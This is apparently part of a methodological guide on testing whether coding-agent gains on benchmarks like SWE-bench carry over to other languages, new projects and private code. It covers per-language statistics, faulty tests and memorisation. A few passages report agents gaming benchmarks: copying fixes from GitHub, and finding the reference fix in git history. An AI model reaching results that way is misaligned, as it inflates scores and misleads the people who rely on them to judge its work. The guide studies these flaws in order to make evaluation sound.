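An overall score on a multilingual benchmark doesn't show whether a method helps in each language. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new way of collecting training examples raised a 124-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.33 points, averaged over three training runs. None of the training projects appeared in the benchmark, so this is good evidence that the method helps on new projects. But 2.33 points is seven tasks out of 300, an average of less than one per language.

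### Is Python easier?

Models usually score higher on Python than on other languages, and training data is the obvious explanation. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) converted 1,963 issues in eight languages into tasks where the model has to write a test that reproduces the bug. They ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold on a 340-task subset. Python was the only language with a success rate above the overall rate in all 12.

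The strongest combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, succeeded on 33 of 40 Python tasks and 21 of 40 C++ tasks. The 95% intervals are 68% to 91% for Python and 38% to 67% for C++, if the tasks are independent.

The Python tasks differ from the others in more than language, though. They are almost certainly taken from SWE-bench Verified, since there were 500 before filtering, from 12 projects. That would make them old, reviewed for clarity and likely to be in the models' training data. They are also smaller, with the developers' test changes averaging 24 lines, compared with 79 for Java and 294 for C++. Kusama and colleagues suggest that the size of the C++ tasks partly explains the low scores on them.

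On *LoLBench*, whose tasks are large changes to large systems, Python isn't the easiest language by every measure. The table gives the share of fail-to-pass tests that agents passed, averaged over 28 combinations of model and scaffold. It leaves out C#, which has only two tasks.

| Language | Tasks | Largest project | Fail-to-pass tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7 | PHP (4 tasks) | 48.5% |
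| Rust | 8 | Rust compiler (4) | 46.3% |
| Python | 25 | CPython (18) | 31.7% |
| TypeScript | 4 | TypeScript compiler (4) | 21.7% |
| Go | 18 | Kubernetes (7) | 13.5% |
| Java | 36 | OpenJDK (14) | 6.0% |

The order changes when ranked by resolved tasks. The best combination resolved 32% of the Python tasks, while the best results for Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11% and 14%. No combination resolved a TypeScript task. The measures can give different orders partly because the pass rate pools all the tests, so a task with dozens of easy tests counts for more than a task with two.

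The top two and bottom two languages in the table are all statically typed, so typing alone can't explain the order. Project size may matter more. OpenJDK averages 7.7 million lines of code and CPython 1.3 million. The language labels are also imprecise because the benchmark assigns each project one language. It counts CPython as Python, although the core of the interpreter is written in C.

### When the gain depends on the language

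A team can't tell from differences in scores whether a method's gain carries over. Kusama and colleagues ran the same models in two scaffolds, MSWE-agent and MOpenHands, which are multilingual versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands. Their results allow a rough test, in which the team treats the switch from MSWE-agent to MOpenHands as the method and calculates the gain for each language.

| Language | Tasks | Sonnet 5 in MSWE-agent | Sonnet 5 in MOpenHands | Gain with Sonnet 5 (95% interval) | Gain with GPT-5.6 Luna |
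|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45 | 22% | 80% | +58 (41 to 75) | +31 |
| C | 40 | 25% | 63% | +38 (17 to 58) | +18 |
| Go | 45 | 18% | 47% | +29 (11 to 47) | 0 |
| Rust | 45 | 44% | 71% | +27 (7 to 46) | −9 |
| Python | 40 | 43% | 68% | +25 (4 to 46) | +10 |
| C++ | 40 | 18% | 43% | +25 (6 to 44) | +10 |
| JavaScript | 45 | 38% | 53% | +16 (−5 to 36) | +4 |
| Java | 40 | 43% | 38% | −5 (−26 to 16) | −5 |

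The intervals treat the runs in the two scaffolds as unrelated, so they are probably too wide for these tasks. They also ignore that tasks share projects, which makes them too narrow for new projects.

With Sonnet 5, the switch appears to help a lot in TypeScript and not at all in Java, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same switch raised the Java success rate from 15% to 45%, so the gain depends on the model as well as the language. It may also depend on the projects, since all the TypeScript tasks in the full benchmark come from three projects.

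*LoLBench* reports a similar reversal on much thinner evidence. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code resolved eight of the 25 Python tasks (32%) and OpenCode, another scaffold, resolved two (8%). Of the seven C and C++ tasks, OpenCode resolved one (14.3%) and Claude Code none. OpenCode also passed more of the C and C++ fail-to-pass tests, 65.4% against 59.4%, but those tests come from the same seven tasks. The Python gap isn't conclusive either, because even if the 25 tasks were independent, an exact test that ignores the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.07.

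### Three methods that changed language

The call-graph team's method relies on language-specific tools, so the most useful evidence for them comes from moving other such methods to a new language.

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes several tests for a reported bug, runs them under a debugger, and turns the findings into a written diagnosis for the model that will make the fix. For Python, the agent uses the standard debugger, PDB. To move to Go, the researchers replaced PDB with Delve, a Go debugger, and kept the overall design.

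On 50 Go bugs from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Doctor resolved 18 (36%), mini-SWE-agent 16 (32%) and live-SWE-agent 15 (30%). SWE-Doctor's two-task lead over mini-SWE-agent means little, because scores vary between runs. When the same researchers repeated runs on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks with a smaller model, the scores of SWE-Doctor and mini-SWE-agent had standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2 points, respectively. The difference between one run of each would therefore have a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with a lead of 4 points in Go.

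Guo and colleagues call their choice of DeepSeek-V4-Pro conservative because SWE-Doctor had shown its smallest advantage in Python with that model. On SWE-bench Pro, the model resolved 58.9% of the Python tasks with SWE-Doctor and 57.9% with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of one task. This choice makes a large gain in Go more impressive, but a small gain would be nearly impossible to detect with 50 tasks.

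Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) took the same approach with more languages in *DAIRA*. Their agent records which functions a program calls as it runs, and a model rewrites the recording as a short report. The agent's command and the recording format are the same in every language, but the researchers built a separate recorder for each, using compiler instrumentation for C and C++, the debugging and profiling interfaces for Java, and the built-in TracePoint feature for Ruby.

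| Language | Tasks | Solved by SWE-agent | Solved by DAIRA | Gain in points | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 327 | 371 | 8.8 | 13.5% |
| C and C++ | 42 | 24 | 27 | 7.1 | 12.5% |
| Ruby | 44 | 25 | 28 | 6.8 | 12.0% |
| Java | 43 | 22 | 25 | 7.0 | 13.6% |

The relative improvements are similar because each of the three new groups gained exactly three tasks, and the groups are about the same size and started from similar scores. Together, the new languages gained nine tasks out of 129, or 7.0 points. Without task-by-task results, a reader can only calculate an unpaired interval, which runs from about −5 to 19 points. The headline improvement of 13.32% across all languages mostly reflects the Python result, since 500 of the 629 tasks are Python.

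Nine extra tasks are still mild evidence that the gain carries over, particularly as no group got worse, but they don't show that the recorder is the reason. In Python, an agent with the new workflow but no recorder solved 68.2%, against 65.4% for plain SWE-agent. The instructions alone therefore accounted for nearly a third of the gain, and they don't need porting to other languages. To show that the ported recorders work, Liu and colleagues would have to repeat that comparison in the other languages.

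In the third case, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) applied an agent to Java without redesigning it. *Kozuchi Agent* guides an open-weight 27-billion-parameter model through eight phases, from reproducing the bug to checking the patch. They run it eight times per issue and use the tests from all eight runs to choose a patch. It resolved 374 of the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 41 of the 128 Java tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench*.

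The agent scored 32% in Java, with an interval from 25% to 41%, and 74.8% in Python. The drop is weak evidence about the method, since the Java tasks may be harder for every agent. The agent divided its messages among the phases in similar proportions in both languages, so the workflow does run on Java. It also ranked fourth of 42 systems on the Java leaderboard, although the other systems used different models.

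The team would want to know how the same model does in Java without the phases and tools. Bahrami and colleagues list controlled comparisons only for the number of runs and the way of choosing a patch, and leave tests without the phases and tools to future work. Their results show that an agent can work in a new language, but not how much its design contributes there.

### What makes a port the same method

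If the call-graph team writes a Go version of its method, some changes will be unavoidable, but others would make it a different method. The team should decide which changes fall into each group before looking at any Go results.

| Part of the step | What to do in the Go version |
|---|---|
| Parser, call resolver, rule for spotting function names in an issue | Rebuild |
| Commands and file endings in the prompt, such as `pytest` and `.py` | Translate, in the runs with and without the step |
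| Length of the shortlist, depth of the search through the graph | Keep, or tune on Go development projects within a budget set in advance |
| Rule for ranking locations, form in which the model sees them | Keep |

A reasonable way to check that two versions use the same method is to see whether one paragraph can describe both accurately without naming a language. For example, "Find the functions that the issue names, follow calls outward, and show the model the nearest ten" can describe both a Python and a Go version. If the Go version also asks a model to guess the calls that the parser missed, the paragraph no longer describes both. That step may improve the Go results, but the gain is evidence about a new method, which the team would also have to test in Python.

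Tuning needs a limit because it can make a port look better or worse than it is. The Python version had months of work, so a Go version that had one afternoon might fail only because it was tuned too little. Tuning it on the Go test projects, on the other hand, would inflate the gain. The baseline should get the same care, because a scaffold that has only run on Python may have its own problems in Go.

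The team can also check the port before measuring any gain. For each task in a set of Go development projects, it runs the step and records whether the shortlist includes a function that the gold patch changed. Suppose it does for 70% of Python tasks, 68% of Go tasks and 30% of Ruby tasks. If the gain then disappears in Go, the port probably isn't the cause, because the shortlists were about as good as in Python. Losing the gain in Ruby would not be a fair test of the method, because most of the Ruby shortlists included no function that the gold patch changed.

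The team can find the cause of a low figure by running the Ruby projects' test suites and recording which functions call which. If the graph misses calls that are plain in the source text, the port has bugs. If Ruby resolves the missing calls only at runtime, the static approach can't find them, and the claim should exclude Ruby.

### Choosing languages for a test

Testing on whichever languages a benchmark offers makes the results hard to interpret. Java and Go are both statically typed and both use braces, so a gain in both could come from either property. It is better to choose languages that vary these properties separately.

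| | Braces around blocks | Indentation or keywords |
|---|---|---|
| **Types checked before the program runs** | TypeScript, Java | OCaml, Haskell |
| **Types checked while it runs** | JavaScript, PHP | Python, Ruby |

If the step improves results more in the top row than in the bottom row in both columns, types are a plausible reason. If the columns differ but the rows don't, the parsers and the syntax are worth checking. The top right cell will be the hardest to fill, because OCaml and Haskell have fewer projects with usable issues and models have been trained on less code in them. Without that cell, a team can still compare typed with untyped languages that use braces, and compare untyped languages that use braces with those that don't.

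Comparing similar languages controls for more factors. JavaScript and TypeScript share a syntax, a runtime, a package manager and most test tools, and differ mainly in types. Java and Kotlin share a runtime and build tools and differ in syntax. Each language still needs several projects, or the test will compare individual projects instead of languages, as with Svelte and Material UI.

The team can test the effect of types without comparing different projects. It runs the step on the same TypeScript tasks twice, once with the call resolver using the type annotations and once with it ignoring them. The projects, issues and tests are identical in both runs, so any difference in results comes from what types add to the graph. The model still sees the annotations in the code both times, which is the right comparison if the question is about the tool.

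Each language needs several projects, for the same reason that a test in Python does. Suppose the team takes six projects in each of the eight languages and 15 tasks from each project, 720 tasks in all. If the spread between projects is 4 points, as assumed for the Python test, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the average gain over all the languages, 2.8 for the difference between the typed and untyped halves, and 3.9 for a single language. These figures leave out any variation between languages beyond what their projects explain. A test of this size can therefore show whether the step helps on average and whether types make a large difference, but it can't rank the languages.

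### Why twelve tasks in a language settle nothing

Many multilingual results rest on far fewer tasks than that. Suppose the call-graph step has the same effect in Ruby as in Python. Of all tasks, it solves 9% that the model would otherwise have failed and fails 3% that the model would otherwise have solved, so the true gain is 6 points. On 12 Ruby tasks, the step would change the outcome of one or two on average.

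| What the team sees on 12 tasks | If the true gain is 6 points | If the step does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 55% | 32% |
| No difference | 32% | 36% |
| Fewer tasks solved | 13% | 32% |

The step that works shows no gain 45% of the time, and a step that changes just as many outcomes at random shows a gain 32% of the time. No likely result would distinguish the two steps. For a two-sided p-value below 0.05, at least six of the 12 tasks would have to change, all in the step's favour.

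Testing more languages makes a misleading result more likely if the team interprets each language's result separately. With nine languages, 12 tasks in each and a true gain of 6 points in every language, the chance that at least one shows a loss is about 70%. The team would then probably report that the step works in most languages but works poorly in, say, PHP, and someone might spend a month investigating why.

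Showing that a gain differs between two languages is harder than showing a gain in one, because both gains are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a step adds 6 points in Python and none in Ruby, a team would need about 500 tasks in each language, and more if tasks share a project. With fewer, it should report one average gain across languages, publish the counts for each language, and make separate claims only for languages where it has enough projects to support them.

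## Finding out why a gain shrinks on new projects

The call-graph step gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but an average of only 4 points across the 12 test projects. Before looking for a cause, the team should check whether chance could explain the drop. The standard errors of the two gains, allowing for differences between projects, are about 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 1.5²), or 2.9 points. Chance alone often produces a drop of 2 points. If the step had gained nothing on the test projects, the 6-point drop would be about two standard errors, and the team would have good reason to investigate.

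The investigation should start with faults in the evaluation, which are cheaper to find than faults in the method.

### Set-ups that break on new projects

If the step really adds 6 points but a broken set-up makes 46% of the tasks impossible to pass, the team measures a gain of only 0.54 × 6 = 3.2 points.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) ran SWE-bench tasks in its own evaluator. When it applied the gold patch to 50 tasks, 23 (46%) still failed. Nine of these failures came from Django and sympy, which have their own test commands, while the evaluator used pytest. In seven others, the test names that pytest generated no longer matched those in SWE-bench's records.

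The basic check is therefore to run every task with the gold patch, which should always pass, and with an empty patch, which should always fail. This check misses faults that only an agent triggers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, describes tasks where a correct fix also updates a sample file that the hidden tests modify. The old grader couldn't apply its test changes on top of the agent's, and 44 runs failed for that reason alone. When this kind of fault occurs, the log ends in a set-up error instead of a failed assertion.

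The step can also break, which affects only the runs that use it. If its parser crashes on newer Python syntax, the model may get an empty shortlist for a whole project. For each project, the team should count how often the step returned anything and how often runs with and without the step ended in an error. Recalculating the gain without the broken projects shows whether crashes explain the drop, but the gain with those projects included is the one users would get.

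### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as the `get_annotation` import in pylint. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that isn't described in the issue. For example, one sympy issue is about a single missing root in the function `nthroot_mod`, but its tests come from a pull request that also fixed two other problems. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

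OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In eight months, the best resolved rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then reported a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't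 publish labels for individual tasks in either audit. Other teams therefore can't use its findings to exclude the broken ones.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) offers a check that outsiders can run for overly strict tests. Two language models read a task's description and tests, and judge whether a competent developer's correct fix could fail. The check flags a task only if both models judge that it could. On 206 held-out tasks, it flagged 89% of those known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro's public tasks.

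To test the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions. Of these, 61% passed. Looser tests can pass incorrect patches too, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. The flags clearly identify a real difference between tasks, but the 61% overstates how many patches were correct.

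Other audits of Pro also found many faults but counted them differently. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), though for 247 of these the main fault was in the grading set-up or the environment, not in what the tests asked for. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Some of the researchers work at Scale AI, which made the original benchmark, so they have a reason to want it kept in use. But whenever a task's instruction was repaired, a second engineer had to solve the task from the text alone. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the Pro runs it reviewed.

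The rate of faulty tasks also varies between benchmarks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes an automated quality check that kept 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, while the same check kept 93% in SWE-bench Multilingual and 97% in DeepSWE.

These differences can change a gain even when the method works equally well everywhere. Suppose the step never changes the outcome of a flagged task. With 23% of Verified flagged, an overall gain of 6.0 points means a gain of 7.8 points on the unflagged tasks. If 35% of a benchmark were flagged, the same 7.8-point gain on unflagged tasks would produce an overall gain of 5.1 points.

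To check for this, the team compares the gain on unflagged tasks in both benchmarks. The team has to flag tasks by reading them, because excluding tasks that the agent failed would distort the comparison. The team can also check how many of the 30 extra tasks on Verified were flagged. If many were, the step may have helped the model match unstated details, which is unlikely to carry over to new projects.

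Weak tests instead let wrong patches pass. In an early study, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (*SWE-Bench+*, 2024) read 251 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and judged that 31% had passed only because the tests were weak. Strengthened tests exist for Verified, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they reject 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The test developers first had to correct 53 tasks where the new tests fitted only the reference patch. If the step mostly produces half-finished fixes, regrading both sets of runs with the stronger tests will reduce the gain on Verified too.

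### Harder and easier tasks

Suppose the test projects are easier than Verified, and the model already resolves 80% of their tasks without the step. The team could describe the results in several ways:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Test projects |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without the step | 40% | 80% |
| Resolved with the step | 46% | 84% |
| Gain in percentage points | 6 | 4 |
| Increase in solved tasks | 15% | 5% |
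| Net share of failures fixed | 10% | 20% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.245 | 0.272 |

The step looks worse on the test projects by the first two measures of gain, better by the third, and about the same by the last. The odds of solving a task are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log(0.46 / 0.54) − log(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.245

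log(0.84 / 0.16) − log(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.272

In other words, the step multiplies the odds of success by about 1.28 on Verified and 1.31 on the test projects.

Percentage points are the right scale for deciding whether to use the step, because they show how many extra tasks per hundred it solves, and the team can weigh that against the cost. Log-odds are better for judging whether the step has become less effective or the new tasks just leave less room for improvement. A method that multiplies the odds of solving a task by 1.28 adds 6 points to a model that solves 40% of tasks, but only 0.6 points to one that solves 97%.

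Dan and colleagues use odds for a similar reason. They ran three models with resolved rates from 84% to 98%. For all three, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task. Doubling the odds raises the resolved rate by about 7 points at 84% and 1 point at 98%. This is a correlation in recorded runs, and agents that test at the end may already have been close to finishing.

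Comparing gains in log-odds, however, assumes that a method multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, which a real method may not do. Even if it does, the overall gain depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. For example, a model might resolve 50% of tasks on each of two benchmarks. If every task on the first has a 50% chance of success, multiplying the odds by 1.28 adds 6.1 percentage points. If half the tasks on the second have a 95% chance and half have a 5% chance, the same multiplier adds only 1.2 points, even though both benchmarks started with the same average score.

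To check whether a different mix of task difficulty explains the drop, the team runs the model several times without the step and groups tasks by how often it solved them. It then measures the gain in each group with fresh runs of both versions. If it reused the grouping runs as the baseline, tasks that the model had failed by bad luck would seem to improve. If the gains on the old and new projects match within each group, the mix of difficulty explains the drop.

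### What the model remembers

A model trained on a project may have learned where things are in its code, or even the fix. That raises its score both with and without the call-graph step, so the gain from the step doesn't necessarily change. If the model has already learned which file holds Django's database fields, the step adds little, and the gain should be larger on unfamiliar projects. But if seeing the right function helps the model reproduce a published fix, the gain should be smaller on unfamiliar projects.

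One way to check whether a model remembers a project from training is to ask it a question it shouldn't be able to answer from the information given. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file needed editing. The models were right on 60% to 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, such as numpy and pandas, the paper gives a maximum of 53%, although its chart shows 55% and 56% for the two best models. Some issues mention the file, but the gap remains when those issues are excluded.

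To help separate memory of particular tasks from familiarity with a project, Liang and colleagues also collected 217 issues, mostly newer, from SWE-bench's own projects. The paper's text and chart again disagree, giving scores of 50% to 68% in the text and 43% to 59% in the chart. On the chart's figures, models did about as well on these issues as on those from other projects, which suggests that they remembered Verified's tasks more than its projects. In a second test, which supports this, the researchers deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them without a specification. In Claude 4 Opus's versions, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the real fix for Verified, compared with 18.2% for the newer issues and 13.9% for other projects.

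Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file the fix edited for 65% of Verified's tasks, but for only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and 12% to 17% from SWE-rebench. Part of this gap must come from Verified's small fixes, since naming every file is easier when there is only one. A fairer comparison is the share of tasks where the model named at least one correct file, which was 73% for Verified, 43% for BeetleBox and about 35% for SWE-rebench.

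OpenAI found more direct evidence of memorisation. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact change to a Django validation rule. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included the Django version that introduced a parameter the issue never asks for.

These studies show that models have seen the tasks, but they didn't compare runs with and without a method, so they can't show whether a method's gain depends on memorisation.

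In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise a project without changing what it does, in four ways: rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code around the bug. Renaming turns Django's `QuerySet` into something like `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looks, including in the issue. When they changed the code itself, they checked that the bug was still there and that the other tests still passed.

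| Model | Original | All four changes | Renaming only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | not run |

Renaming causes most of the drop in performance. Agents spent over 80% of their extra actions on the disguised projects exploring the code, not editing or testing it.

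Memory isn't the only possible reason for the model's drop on Verified, because good names help any reader and the disguised name `LedgerSuite` is misleading for a database query. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and its resolved rate stayed at 17.27%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a drop of the same size in log-odds would be only about 6 points from such a low starting score. That is six tasks, which is hard to detect with 110.

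To test a gain this way, the team needs four sets of runs, with and without the step on both the original and the disguised projects. If the step gains 6 points on the originals and 5.5 on the disguised versions, familiar names aren't producing the gain, but if it gains only 1 point on the disguised versions, they probably are. An unchanged gain doesn't fully rule out memory, since a model may recognise a bug by its logic. The runs also need network access turned off, because a model that looks up a fix resembles one that remembers it. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

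### Choices fitted to the development projects

The team may have fitted the step to the twelve projects. Like memorisation, this would produce a large gain on Verified and a small one elsewhere, but the cause would be the method rather than the model. Trying other models helps to distinguish the two causes. If the gain shrinks with every model, including those that do badly on the file-naming test, the method is the more likely cause.

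Testing on newer issues from the development projects also helps explain why a gain shrinks. A rule that the team wrote for Django's conventions should still work on last month's Django issues, but remembering a published fix won't help with them. If the gain is 6 points on Verified, 6 on new issues from the same projects and 1 on other projects, the step suits the development projects but not others. If the gains are 6, 1 and 1, either the model remembered the Verified tasks or the team fitted the step to those tasks.

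The team can also run old versions of its method on the test projects. Suppose version 1 gained 4 points on Verified and version 3 gained 6, but both gain 4 on the test projects. The later tuning then added 2 points on Verified that did not carry over to the test projects. Once the team has seen these results, the test projects are no longer a fresh test, so it should record its main result first.

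### A property that really changes the gain

The remaining possibility is that the step works as designed but doesn't suit some projects. The team's written claim already includes one condition for the gain, that the static call graph must find a target for at least 70% of calls. Varying this share within each project is a better test than comparing projects above and below 70%, because projects with many runtime lookups may also be larger, older or more likely to be web applications.

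The simplest way is to damage the call graph on purpose. The team takes projects where the graph is nearly complete, deletes known targets at random until a chosen share remains, and runs the step on the same tasks each time. Invented results might look like this:

| Calls with a known target | Gain from the step |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 points |
| 70% | 5 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 30% | 0 points |

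If the development projects average 80% and the test projects 65%, interpolating between the rows predicts gains of about 6 and 4.3 points. The team measured 6 and 4, so this property could explain the whole drop. If the gain had stayed at 6 points even with 30% of the calls, the property in the claim would be the wrong one.

Random deletion doesn't quite match real code, where runtime lookups cluster in particular places, such as event-handling code. A closer test uses the method of Chen and colleagues to rewrite direct calls as lookups like `HANDLERS[event.kind](event)`, keeping a rewrite only if the same tests pass and fail as before. The rewrites also make the code harder for the model to read, so the team has to rerun the model on the rewritten code without the step.

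The team should test the property it named before looking at others. With twelve projects and twenty candidate properties, some property will separate the good results from the bad by luck. A property found this way is a hypothesis to test on the next set of projects.

### Choosing between the causes

The drop can have more than one cause, so the team should recalculate it after each check and stop when chance could explain what remains.

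| Cause | Sign | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The drop is less than about two standard errors | Add test projects | The drop shrinks as projects are added |
| Broken set-up | Runs end in errors; one project scores near zero | Run the gold and empty patches; count errors with and without the step | Gold patches fail, or the step returns nothing |
| Faulty tests | Sensible patches fail on unstated details | Flag tasks from their text and tests, then compare gains on unflagged tasks | The gains match on unflagged tasks |
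| Harder or easier tasks | The score without the step is very different | Compare gains in log-odds and within groups of equal difficulty | The gains match within groups |
| Memorised tasks or projects | The model names files or fixes it hasn't seen | Disguise the development projects and measure the gain again | The gain shrinks on the disguised versions |
| Choices fitted to the development projects | Later versions improved only on Verified | Run old versions on the test projects; change the model | Tuning added nothing on the test projects, whatever the model |
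| True moderator | The gain follows a property named in advance | Vary that property within projects | The gain changes with it, by enough to explain the drop |

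## What benchmark evidence cannot show about other projects

Suppose the call-graph team has tested its frozen step on a dozen new projects, measured an average gain of 4 points and ruled out faults in the evaluation. The result still comes from public code, automatic tests and one model. A company deciding whether to use the step has private code, developers who review each change and, by the time it decides, probably a newer model.

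### Private code

Scale AI runs models on both the public tasks and the 276 commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro (Deng et al.), so results on the two sets can be compared fairly directly. The commercial tasks come from startup codebases. The table covers the four models that Scale AI ran in mini-SWE-agent on both sets. The scores come from its leaderboards, as the coding-tools company Morph copied them in September 2026.

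| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 (3.7 to 16.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 (8.7 to 22.7) |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 (3.3 to 17.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 (−2.3 to 11.9) |

These intervals treat tasks as independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the intervals would be about 50% wider, and only GPT-5.4's drop would be clearly above zero.

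Comparing the two leaderboards can overstate the drop for older models. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 9.1% on the commercial tasks and 42.7% on the public ones, an apparent drop of 34 points. But the 42.7% comes from a later run with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. Deng and colleagues measured 17.6% in their early runs on the public tasks, which allowed 50 turns and $2 per task. Against that figure, the drop is 8.5 points.

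Even a like-for-like drop has several possible causes:

- Models may have learned the public projects in training, which is the explanation Scale AI had in mind when it bought private code.
- The commercial tasks may simply be harder, or use different languages and frameworks.
- The commercial part may contain more faulty tasks. OpenAI audited only the public part, and outsiders can't check code that Scale AI doesn't release.
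- Some public scores may be too high. A bug report from March 2026 describes agents in mini-SWE-agent finding the reference fix in the project's git history on 21% of 100 public tasks. If the commercial containers had the same flaw, both scores are inflated.

The benchmark's held-out part could help explain why models score lower on commercial code, because its projects are new but still public. If models scored as well there as on the public part, new projects alone couldn't explain the drop. Scale AI doesn't include the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

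The leaderboards compare models rather than methods, but they include one gain that carried over from the public tasks to the commercial ones, where scores were lower. Upgrading from Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 added 6.5 points on the public tasks and 6.8 on the commercial ones.

### What makes industrial code harder

The startup codebases are small compared with those of a large company. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested code-review agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that developers had found and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and asked an agent to review that change. The agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug. They built 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, which average about 3,000 source files each, and 800 from two repositories at one large company, which average over 100,000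 each.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's code. Repository size had no significant effect in the regression after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. The kind of bug mattered more. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible to a reviewer in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's tasks. The rest required knowledge of other files, the project's rules or how the program behaves when it runs. Adjusting for this difference explained only 20% of the gap. With only two industrial repositories, the study can't show whether the gap is typical of industrial code or specific to these two.

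*PACE-Bench* is a set of 43 tasks from Alibaba in which an agent is given a product requirements document and must change an existing enterprise codebase. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* that the accepted changes had a median of 1,465 lines in 15 files. A language model judged the agents' work against 750 expert-checked criteria. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 78 out of 100 but fully delivered only six of the 43 requests (14%).

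Here too, the number of changed lines or files had almost no correlation with the score. Tasks averaged 75.0 when their requirements were mostly written down and 56.8 when the agent had to infer more than half of them.

These results are mixed evidence for the call-graph step. A call graph could help most with bugs that depend on other files, but it contains no business rules. Only running the method with and without the step on such code would show whether it helps, and a team without access to any can sometimes use somebody else's. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) keeps a production mobile app private and provides hosted evaluation. Its best result was 12%, and the same model's score varied up to sixfold between scaffolds, so a method's effect on that codebase could be large.

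Private benchmarks can also have very few tasks. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of attempts on licensed company code, the best result among eight configurations. That score averages eight attempts at each of ten tasks, so replacing one task the model always solved with one it never solved would lower it by 10 points.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

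A project may reject a change that passes its tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written and asked them to overlook missing tests.

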